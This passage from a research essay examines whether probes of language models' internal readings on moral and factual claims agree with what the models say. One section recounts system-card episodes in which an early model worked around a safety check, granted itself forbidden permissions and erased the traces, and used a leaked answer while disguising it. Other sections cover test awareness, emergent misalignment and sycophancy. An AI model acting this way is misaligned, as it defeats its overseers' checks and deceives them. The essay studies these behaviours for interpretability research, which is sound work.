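The scoring limits the conclusions further, because Alizadeh and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the human one. If a model had a moral view that differed from the consensus, this scoring would count it as an error. The results are still good evidence that base models can reproduce common moral judgments without being given any labels for the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, supports this narrower conclusion. In that account, the methods succeed when the pre-trained model's expectations approximate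 the process that generated the data, which for these datasets was people making moral judgments. The models may also have seen some of the ETHICS labels in training.

One advantage of using base models as a reference point is that developers have not yet trained them to give approved answers. A more informative study would run ICM on the base and chat versions of a model with the same contested questions, then compare each version's labels with its ordinary answers. If the labels and answers matched in the base version but not in the chat version, the later training would be the likely cause of the mismatch. But labels and answers are both outputs, so a model that consistently gave approved answers could also produce approved ICM labels.

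## When prompting or training changes what a model says, does the internal reading follow?

Training may change the internal reading as well as the answers. To test this, researchers can change a model's answers on purpose, with an instruction or further training, and compare the readings before and after. If only the answers change, they should no longer match the reading. If the reading changes too, the two will still agree, even though the original model would have answered differently.

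### Telling a model to be unbiased

The mildest intervention is an instruction to answer without bias or stereotypes. Models often give better answers when they receive it, an effect that researchers call moral self-correction. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, examined the effect inside Mistral 7B, a model now long out of date. They used three tasks:

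- **BBQ:** questions about social groups that give too little information to answer, so the unbiased choice is "unknown".
- **Winogender:** choosing "she", "he" or "they" for a person described by occupation.
- **RealToxicity:** completing a fragment of text without adding anything toxic.

The instructions improved the results on all three tasks. On the two multiple-choice tasks, all of the improvement came in the first round of correction, while the text completions kept improving for several rounds.

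For the completions, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic text. They then measured how far the model's hidden states lay from the classifier's "nontoxic" direction, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The range fits the usual cosine distance,

distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *w*),

where *h* is the hidden state and *w* is the nontoxic direction. From layer 23 onward, the distance fell from about 1.03 at worst to 0.98 at best. For the other two tasks the researchers measured similarity to the hidden states of ten biased statements, and the change was just as slight.

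The corrections also looked superficial in the completions themselves. In 87 percent of 300 sampled cases, the model kept the toxic phrase and added harmless text after it. One completion about a footballer's suspension repeated the insult "a bunch of cowards" in every round, then added that many people had found the remark insensitive. Liu and colleagues proposed that self-correction is a shortcut to a better answer and leaves the immorality in the hidden states largely in place.

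The small drop in distance is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A distance of 1 means the hidden state is unrelated to the direction, and with thousands of dimensions almost any text will land near 1. When the researchers put the correct answer into the instruction, accuracy rose to 100 percent, but the reading stayed far from its moral extreme. Even from such small differences alone, a classifier could predict with 88 to 98 percent accuracy whether one instruction would fix an answer that another had got wrong. We can't call the drop small without knowing how far apart toxic and harmless texts normally lie on the same scale.

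Liu, Mao and colleagues followed a related model, Zephyr 7B, over more rounds in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (October 2025). Its performance leveled off after one round on multiple-choice questions and after about six on text completion, and its uncertainty fell. In one test, the researchers inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, and the internal reading immediately became more toxic despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds.

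The researchers conclude that their results support the superficial hypothesis, and suggest that the pre-training data may have included similar exchanges. The leveling off is weak evidence for that hypothesis, since a deep correction would also level off. The inserted instructions are stronger evidence, because they show that the reading follows the latest instruction. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, likewise attribute self-correction to shortcuts in how training texts are phrased.

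Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, found evidence that the internal change may not be negligible. They asked six small models to revise a text or a described action, then measured the shift by subtracting the average hidden state of the first response from that of the revision. The shift pointed partly along directions that separate moral from immoral actions, including one built from the ETHICS dataset. They then added the shift to the hidden states without instructing the models to revise. At the best settings, this reduced toxicity in all six models by more than the instruction had.

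However, Lee and colleagues averaged over the words of each response, and the revision contained different words, so the shift may reflect milder text rather than a changed evaluation. None of these self-correction studies read a verdict on an act or used a scale whose ends have a clear meaning.

### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues used such a scale to test whether a model that plays a historical character comes to represent the character's false beliefs as true. They chose ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic figures, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they generated 120 false claims that the persona would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

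They induced each persona in four ways:

- **Prompting:** a description of the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- **Examples:** up to 32 biographical questions and answers placed in the prompt.
- **Role-play fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers written in character.
- **Open Character Training:** training the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then training it on self-descriptions in character.

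Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation in character 100 percent of the time with the prompt and 98 percent of the time after role-play fine-tuning.

To measure the internal effect of training, the researchers fitted a truth probe to each model. They scaled its scores as Wu and Shi did, but for truth instead of motives, so that in each model known false statements average 0 and known true ones average 1. The lift is a claim's score on this scale after training minus its score before.

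On Llama, role-play fine-tuning raised the internal reading for the personas' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. The reading for claims that were accepted in the persona's time and are still true was 0.86. The reading for the false beliefs therefore started at about 0.38, well above 0, perhaps because these were once respectable theories and not obvious errors.

The researchers used two behavioral tests, adapted from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), to check how firmly the model held to a claim. In the challenge test, they wrote the claim into the model's side of the conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model then judged whether the response defended the claim, retracted it or hedged. In the generalization test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge decided whether the answer was consistent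 with the claim. In the original version, for example, a model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes had to write code for a smart oven.

After role-play fine-tuning, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs 14 percent of the time and reasoned from them 34.5 percent of the time. In one exchange, the model, playing Darwin, said that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, it stayed in character but withdrew the claim, replying that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

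Role-play had some effect on the readings. The original model's probe gave higher scores to a persona's own false beliefs than to falsehoods the persona would have rejected, for all 15 personas under both prompting and role-play fine-tuning. But this effect was far too small to make the false beliefs look true.

Open Character Training had a deeper effect. Llama defended the persona's false beliefs 62 percent of the time and reasoned from them 70 percent of the time. It also denied modern truths unknown to the persona far more often than the original model did. The paper reports that the internal reading moved by 0.124. This is how much the reading for the persona's false beliefs rose relative to the reading for the rejected falsehoods at layer 30, whereas the earlier 0.05 is a plain rise. Layer 56 is the better place to look, because the original truth probe still worked there but fell to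 chance at layer 30 when the researchers put test statements into chat format. At layer 56, the relative rise was 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for role-play fine-tuning.

The size of the effect also depends on the calibration. The relative rise at layer 56 was only 0.04 with the original model's probe and anchors, but 0.39 with the original probe's direction and the trained model's anchors. All three versions are positive, so character training probably did change the reading, but it is uncertain by how much.

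### Training on bad medical advice

Sturgeon and colleagues compared these personas with separate models that showed emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The examples here were mostly bad medical advice. This training raised Llama's rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from zero to 6 percent.

These models were tested on a different set of claims, in 13 categories. Scores rose most for "historical evil", which combines denying atrocities with praising the people who committed them. On Llama, the scores for these falsehoods rose by 0.28. In behavioral tests across all 13 categories, the model defended false claims 56 percent of the time and reasoned from them 82 percent of the time. When challenged on the claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was reasonable and harmless, a misaligned model acknowledged the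 doubt and repeated the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement of the reading | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 (relative rise, layer 30) | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (historical evil only) | 56% | 82% |

The difference between role-play and misalignment held up in two checks. The first used the original probe and anchors, because misalignment training had turned the truth direction considerably (the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58) and the new probe might have exaggerated the lift. With the original probe, the lift for atrocity denial was larger, at 0.48 instead of 0.29. The second check matched the amount of training, because the misaligned models had seen many more examples than the role-play models. A character model trained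 on the same number of examples, 7,049, defended its false claims 3 percent of the time, versus 46 percent for the misaligned model in that comparison.

### The moral claims moved less

Most of this evidence concerns facts. The persona claims had to be objectively false, not subjective or debatable, which left little room for moral judgments. The misalignment categories include moral claims, but these moved much less on Llama than the headline figure suggests.

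| Category | Kind of claim | Example of a "false" claim | Lift, Llama 3.3 70B | Lift, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrocity denial | Factual | The Holocaust was invented | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Praise for perpetrators | Mixed | Stalin was a great leader who saved his country | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Conspiracy theories | Factual | The moon landing was staged | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Betrayal | Moral | You should break promises when they are inconvenient | 0.13 | 0.07 |
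| Crime | Mostly moral | Shoplifting is a smart way to get what you need | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Basic morality | Moral | Torturing animals for fun is acceptable | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Violence | Mostly moral | Genocide can be justified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Simple facts | Factual | Paris is the capital of Germany | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, even simple facts, and a category's lift did not reliably predict how often they defended its claims. So for a claim like "genocide can be justified", Llama's behavior changed a good deal while the reading barely moved, which looks more like role-play than a new moral outlook.

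The 56 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Some of it may come from a general tendency to defend any statement that appears in the model's own turn, even "Paris is the capital of Germany." That tendency can't explain all of it, because the same model defended true statements only 35 percent of the time.

The small rise in the probe's scores for moral claims could also come from the probe itself, which was trained on facts and may register a change in moral evaluation only faintly. The labels are another difficulty, because a language model wrote the moral pairs and labeled the "aligned" stance true. The direction of the change also varied with the training set. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure code instead of medical advice, the score for atrocity denial still rose, by 0.23, but the scores for claims favoring AI dominance over people and claims favoring betrayal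 fell by 0.36 and 0.31, meaning the probe rated them as more false than before.

In a small pilot experiment from 2026, a model's internal reading on a political question moved in the opposite direction from its training. The experimenter trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 17,439 answers that followed political guidelines, including the position that Taiwan is a province of China. The share of the model's answers that followed the guidelines rose from 68 to 93.5 percent. But on an internal axis running from "province" to "independent state", "Taiwan" moved 0.62 standard deviations toward independence, although it stayed on the province side.

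The training may have changed what the model says while leaving a contrary representation inside it. The evidence is very thin, though, because the experiment covered one model and one topic, with a single run per condition. The training also appears to have disturbed the measuring tool, because a related signal rose even for words unrelated to the guidelines.

### The same words with different readings

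Role-play fine-tuning and misalignment training suggest that a shallow change alters a model's words but leaves a gap between them and the internal reading that can be detected with a probe, while a deep change shifts both together. Experiments on factual claims show that whether a change is shallow or deep does not depend simply on whether it came from prompting or training.

Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts either through a highly persuasive prompt or by training it on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. After either method, a standard truth probe usually scored the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. But the prompted model often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the model trained on documents usually kept it. A prompt can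 therefore change both what a model says and what the probe reads without making the model hold to the claim when challenged, and only the behavioral test shows this difference.

This seems to conflict with the weak effect of prompting in the Darwin study. The most likely explanation is that Slocum and colleagues argued in their prompts that the claim was true, whereas the Darwin prompt only described a character to play.

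Lampinen and colleagues found a related contrast, but in their experiments role-play alone reversed the readings. They gave Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which the model appears to become convinced that it is conscious. By the end, the readings for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" had reversed, while those for basic science had hardly changed. In another script, two copies of a model argued about consciousness, and the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect.

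The different topics may partly explain the disagreement with Sturgeon and colleagues. A model has much firmer evidence about the aether than about its own consciousness, so a conversation can more easily change the internal reading on consciousness. Contested moral questions may be more like consciousness in this respect, so a few turns of conversation could be enough to make the internal reading on them match what the model says.

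Training can also leave a gap. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, took 12 recent news facts and taught Qwen3.6-27B a false version of each in two ways. For one set of training answers, they had instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had described a coherent world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model saw only questions and answers. They then measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood inside the trained model:

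surviving belief = (average score of true version − average score of false version) / *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated statements.

Every model trained on the instructed answers asserted the false version, but how much of the original belief survived varied widely from fact to fact. After training on the coherent story, most models scored below zero, meaning that the falsehood now ranked above the truth. Someone reading only the answers would not have seen the difference.

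Among the models trained on instructed answers, those that retained more belief in the truth also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions (correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions). Training on the coherent story produced less misalignment than training on instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that models become misaligned because they assert things they still represent as false. This is plausible, but the two kinds of training answers also differed in wording, and a correlation across 12 facts cannot establish the cause.

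This result may be compatible with the finding that misalignment changes the internal reading along with what the model says, because the two studies took readings on different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the facts they had trained the model to deny. Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims about atrocities, crime and other topics, and none of their categories covered the medical advice in the training data. A model could keep an accurate representation of medicine while its readings on history shift.

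Whether the internal reading follows seems to depend on whether the prompt or training presents a claim as true or only as something to say. If developers train a model to condemn cheating by rewarding it for saying that cheating is wrong, a contrary evaluation may remain inside the model, where a probe could detect it. If they train it on a large and coherent body of text in which cheating is wrong, the reading is more likely to change too. If it does, it will match what the model says, whether or not that match amounts to sincerity. This extrapolates from facts to ethics, since Slocum and colleagues list implanting normative beliefs among the things they did not test.

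## What do internal readings show when a model does something it would call wrong?

Models sometimes break rules without being told to, usually while trying to finish a task. Researchers can then compare what the model did with what it wrote at the time and with what was active inside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes several such episodes. They come from early versions of the model and may not reflect how the final version behaved.

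### Guilt over some emptied files

While training the model, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts of its work and checked them with a sparse autoencoder. The check had four steps:

1. Using contrasting pairs of texts, an automated system found features for chosen concepts, including deception, unsafe behavior and distress.
2. The researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if this was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set.
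3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
4. They filtered the rest for concerning behavior and reviewed the worst groups by hand.

In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. A bug in the training setup left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, which solved the task. While the model considered doing this, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic summarizes the model's text at that point as a plan to overwrite the files with empty content. That plan states no moral judgment that the reading could contradict.

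The company nevertheless describes the model as ignoring an implied restriction, an act it "internally represents as morally wrong". It worries that rewarding this behavior could teach the model to ignore other restrictions too. But the model probably did nothing wrong, since the task required removing the files and the tool for doing so was missing by accident. The model may have been overly scrupulous, or the feature may respond to something other than wrongdoing, such as having to settle for a workaround.

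### What the model wrote in other episodes

Other episodes give more text to compare with the readings.

| What the model did | What it wrote | Features active |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied files it could not delete | A plan to overwrite them with empty content | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |
| Tried to get around a safety check | The check "is right to flag it", followed by a workaround | Policy violation, evasion, secrecy |
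| Gave itself forbidden permissions, then erased the traces | A comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean | Strategic manipulation, concealed or deceptive actions |
| Used an answer it was not supposed to see | Its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight" | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The case in which the model erased its traces comes closest to insincerity, because the model gave an innocent reason while features for concealment were active. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe hidden states in words, which described this step as "cleanup to avoid detection". The verbalizer can invent details, so the researchers rely mainly on ideas that recur across several tokens. The text alone also gave some warning, since the model had called its own approach "sneaky".

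In the last episode, the instructions barred the model from reading certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. The model hid this only in its submitted answer. In its written reasoning, it openly discussed how to avoid suspicion, which agrees with the internal readings.

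This episode also contains a rough control. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, and features for cheating became active only once the answer appeared, so they were responding to what had happened.

Another reading from the same episode is harder to interpret. When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features labeled "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" were active. Anthropic suggests that the model regarded this explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But the company concludes that the search was an accident, so the excuse was at least partly true. The features may have reflected the model's later decision to use the answer, or just that it was making an excuse.

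*Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, reports that cover-ups like these occurred in less than 0.001 percent of interactions. It also notes that some of the training acted on the model's written reasoning. This could have taught the model to leave things out, which would make the written reasoning a less reliable record to compare with the internal readings.

### An active concept is not yet a verdict

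Suppose the student in the exam thinks "copying would be shameful, so I won't", and a classmate thinks "there is nothing shameful about copying". Both use the concept of shame, but they reach opposite verdicts. A feature's activation is a single number for how strongly one component is present. We can't tell from it which act the concept is being applied to, or whether the model accepts or rejects that the concept applies. The model might also be predicting that someone else will disapprove.

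Anthropic makes a similar distinction about the safety check. A separate classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that this was appropriate, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to put it back when running the script. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. The verbalizer's output, however, included "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". The researchers concluded that the features track the circumvention of a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". (The classifier blocked the workaround as well, and the model then wrote a clean script.)

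The same caution should apply to the emptied files, because the main reason to read a moral judgment into that episode is the feature's label. The system card shows the texts that activate each feature most and the words it makes more likely, and the label is a short interpretation of these. A feature that is most active on confessions of serious wrongs might also respond to any mention of a shortcut, or to particular wording, as the features for "morally" did.

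Later system cards contain similar findings. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware these were transgressive. A model can represent an action as breaking a rule and still treat it as justified, so this finding, too, falls short of showing that the model judged the actions wrong.

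The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 uses a scale that distinguishes whether a state is present from whether it is connected to the model's behavior, which the earlier labels did not. As quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a score of 1 means the state is absent from the internal readings, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more means the readings connect it to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43 percent of transcripts from automated audits scored 6 or higher, but cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior. Researchers could apply the same scale to guilt to exclude cases where the feature is active but plays no apparent part in the model's choice. A high score would still not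 establish that the model had judged the act wrong.

### Turning features up and down

In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It eventually tried to extract credentials from the memory of a running program, while a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Researchers can test a feature's influence by changing its strength.

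When Anthropic reran the episode with this feature turned down, the model did not consider the search and worked on the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also reduced the searching, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misconduct more likely, while larger increases led mostly to refusals.

The researchers think the feature encodes both the idea of the act and a negative connotation. At low strength it evokes the idea of the act, and at high strength the connotation leads to refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, including "hateful" and "disgusted", but even the closest has a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with it. The refusals are better evidence of an evaluation than activation alone, because they show that the feature can make the model stop. But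 a single reading is ambiguous, because the feature can be active both when the model is more likely to misbehave and when it is about to refuse.

Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files the model had not been asked to delete. The researchers compared the steps before such an action with the steps before the model paused to think in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, readings for positive emotions were higher before the destructive actions, and those for negative emotions were lower. Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

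This comparison includes the kind of control that the guilt episode lacks, and it does not support the general claim that misconduct comes with signs of guilt. But it doesn't rule out guilt in particular episodes, because it used averages, and because it used directions for a range of emotions instead of the guilt feature.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Refusals are convenient for studying whether a model's evaluation of a request is separate from its action internally, because researchers can collect many requests and see which ones the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama and Qwen chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

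The researchers read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the standard markers that end the user's turn. At each point they located two clusters, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to each request the model had handled wrongly.

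Hidden states at the end of the request tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster for harmful requests that the model went on to accept, and closer to the harmless cluster for harmless requests that it went on to refuse. At the end of the prompt, hidden states instead grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. A model could therefore internally group a request with harmful ones and still accept it, or group it with harmless ones and still refuse it.

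The second kind of case makes it less likely that the reading only detects alarming words. Models often wrongly refuse requests that contain such words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", so a reading based only on them should have put many of these requests in the harmful cluster.

Zhao and colleagues derived a harm direction from the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters, and a refusal direction in a similar way. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two was about 0.1, though a low cosine is weak evidence that two directions represent different things. Pushing hidden states along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no.

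The model normally answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Pushing along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". The researchers concluded that only the harm direction changes the model's judgment.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported, because the push changed the model's stated verdict on harm and made it choose the word that doesn't sound like a refusal. The second half is weaker. Pushing along the refusal direction changed the answer for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", but the direction may simply make "No" more likely whatever the question. In that case, the unchanged answer about the cake reveals little about the model's judgment. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers describe the direction's effect as fairly shallow, because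 it directly produces words that mean refusal.

A classifier based on the harm reading correctly classified 75 percent of one group of harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Zhao and colleagues also found that further training that reversed the models' refusals had little effect on the reading. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation of harm and refusal in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions differed most in the late layers.

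However, a single reading may not capture every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo* found that the directions for different kinds of harm were related but distinct.

Harm is also narrower than wrongness. A model could represent a question about picking locks as potentially harmful and still represent answering a locked-out homeowner as right. The results show that a model's evaluation of a request can be separate internally from its response, but they don't show whether the model represents its own response as wrong.

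### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would first need to know whether the model calls the same act wrong. They could describe the emptied files in a new conversation, in several wordings, and ask whether it was wrong for the assistant to empty them. Asking during the task could prompt an apology or an excuse instead of a judgment. If the model answered "wrong", it would have acted against its own stated judgment, and the active guilt feature would fit that judgment. If it answered "acceptable", the feature would seem to conflict with its answer, and researchers would need to explain why. The system card's account of the episode doesn't include such an answer, so we don't know whether the model would call the act wrong.

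The comparison also needs a base rate from harmless episodes. A cutoff at the top 1 percent would flag about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary transcripts for any one feature. With 20 unrelated features, it would flag about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts for at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Because the later steps kept only transcripts with concerning behavior, some striking matches between a feature and an act could be coincidences. Coincidence is less likely for the emptied files, since the feature became active as the model considered that step, but timing in one selected transcript can't replace a base rate.

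Anthropic reported a base rate for awareness of being tested. The verbalizer's output suggested such awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work (0.3 percent), while 7.6 percent of turns in the automated audits showed it in some form. The researchers also built a probe for this state, but it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. A study of guilt should therefore use more than one method to read it.

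The most useful harmless episodes would differ from the original only in that the user gives permission, for example by saying, "You can't delete files here, so just empty them." If the guilt feature became just as active, it would probably be responding to the workaround rather than to wrongdoing. If it became active only without permission, researchers could turn it up and down while asking the model a version of Zhao and colleagues' question, "Was it wrong to empty the files?" If the answer changed, and the "wrong" answer was worded so that it didn't sound like a refusal, that would be evidence that the feature contributes to a moral verdict.

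## What besides insincerity makes words and probe disagree?

Even a well-built probe will sometimes disagree with what a sincere model says. Some of these mismatches are probe errors, but research on factual questions has found other causes, and moral questions introduce more.

### Three kinds of disagreement on facts

The 2023 MIT paper *Cognitive Dissonance* compared the answers of two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the readings of linear probes. It sorted the disagreements into three classes by how confident the model and the probe were and which was right. The moral examples below are invented.

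| Class | Definition on factual questions | Moral illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model is confident and mistaken, while the probe is unsure | The model gives "wrong" a probability of 95 percent for reading a troubled teenager's diary, and the probe gives it 52 percent |
| Heterogeneity | The model and the probe are each more accurate on different groups of questions | The probe does better on one-sentence acts like copying in an exam, and the model does better on long family disputes |
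| "Deception" | Both are confident, they disagree, and the probe is right | The probe gives "wrong" 95 percent for copying in an exam, and the model assures a proud student that it was acceptable |

The researchers put "deception" in quotation marks because a model can meet the definition without intending to mislead anyone. Such cases, in which the model and the probe contradict each other with high confidence, were rare on search-engine questions and science exam questions. They were common only in CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many confident errors.

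Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning, for example, that answers they rated 70 percent likely were right about 70 percent of the time. The comparison also favored the probes because they had learned from many labeled examples, while the models answered without any. After training on correct answers, GPT2-XL beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

The evidence for heterogeneity comes from combining the model's answers with the probe's. On the science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1 percent of the time and its probe 88.6 percent, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5 percent of the time. The model's answers therefore contained correct information that the probe's lacked.

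On CREAK, GPT-J answered correctly only 50.4 percent of the time, about as often as if it had always answered "true". A misplaced cutoff between "true" and "false", like the one Villuri and colleagues found in a newer model, could produce many of the cases counted as "deception". The MIT researchers used one prompt per dataset and thought better prompts would probably change the pattern.

Villuri and colleagues offer a way to distinguish these possibilities when a model's answers are no better than chance. If the model's answer probabilities still rank the cases well, the problem is the cutoff. If only a probe ranks them well, they call the knowledge concealed. If neither does, the model has no hidden verdict that a linear probe can find. In one of their tests, a model had to check where an ant ended up after a few moves on a grid. The probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and the answer probabilities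 only 0.59, though the model had no apparent reason to hide the ant's position. Such a gap can arise because the model makes poor use of its internal information when it answers.

The three classes are harder to apply to ethics because a case counts as "deception" only if the probe is right. Without an answer key, a researcher can't tell "deception" from a probe error when a confident probe contradicts a confident model.

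### Different standards, hedging and uncertainty

The question and the probe may be based on different standards of wrongness. Adultery is legal in many countries where most people condemn it, so a probe trained on examples of lawbreaking could contradict a sincere moral verdict. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses survey scenarios that include a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. He breaks a taboo but hurts nobody, so a probe trained on harmful and harmless acts might give a low reading while the model sincerely answers "wrong". In another scenario, someone who refuses to replace an old rotary phone breaks only a custom.

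Researchers can check for this by asking about harm, legality and custom separately. In a test reported in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model Qwen3 rated how wrong and how harmful various acts were, and the two ratings tended to rise together. When the researchers steered the model toward disgust, it condemned the acts more overall, but the two ratings still tended to rise together. A verdict can therefore depend on both harm and something else.

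A model may also hedge on a contested issue, and the hedge can cover a strong view or a weak one. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 contested questions, including 50 moral dilemmas and 50 questions of public policy. They first made each model pick a side. In new conversations, a user then leaned toward one side and asked for help thinking the question through. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the sign so that positive scores favored the side the model had picked. For each question they computed

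own influence = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2 and user influence = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2,

where *s*₁ is the score when the user leaned toward the model's side and *s*₂ is the score when the user leaned against it.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B each reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies to policy questions. But when the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent. If a probe finds a firm position behind a noncommittal answer, the probe is more likely to be overconfident when the model is Sonnet, while in Muse the reading could reflect a position the model takes when pressed.

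The user may also ask for something other than the model's own verdict. When asked for the best argument for a given side, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. This could produce a large mismatch between a model's words and a probe, but a user who asks for a one-sided argument isn't misled by getting one.

Finally, the model may be uncertain. Xu and colleagues looked for uncertainty by comparing two of their probes, one trained on the deontology part of ETHICS (duties and excuses) and one on the utilitarian part (which situation is more pleasant). Their conflict score is

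*C* = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| · min(*c*₁, *c*₂), with *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two probes' probabilities and *c* measures how confident each probe is. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.42. If the second probability is 0.45, the score falls to 0.045, because that probe is nearly undecided.

The researchers then had the models answer high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios ten times each. Answers varied more when the probes conflicted, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B. A model in this state might answer "wrong" on one run and "acceptable" on the next, so any fixed probe reading would contradict one of those answers.

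Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they warn that harder scenarios might cause both the conflict and the varied answers. Pushing hidden states along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The conflict score accounts for only 8 to 13 percent of the variation in how settled the answers were. It is also unclear what a probe for pleasantness measures in a scenario about duty, so the study is weak evidence that ethical theories compete inside the model.

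### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is the hardest case, because a model that hides its verdict and one that has changed it can give the same answer.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The models first judged "the narrator" and later received the same post as a message from the user. In one post, a juror had hidden that he knew the defendant. A model called the narrator's actions "highly unethical", but told the user only that it might have been beneficial to disclose the connection. Depending on the model, 27.7 to 46.3 percent of the critical judgments disappeared when the post came from the user, and shifts in the other direction were much rarer.

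The user had added no new facts or arguments, which makes a reasoned change of mind unlikely. But the researchers did not add a request for a verdict to the user's message, so the models may have treated some posts as requests for sympathy.

Factual and moral sycophancy may also work differently inside a model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, define factual sycophancy as a shift from correcting a user's false claim to accepting it. Opinion sycophancy is a shift from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion. They trained a probe to recognize each kind and then tested it on the other (AUROC):

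| Model | Training examples | Tested on factual sycophancy | Tested on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
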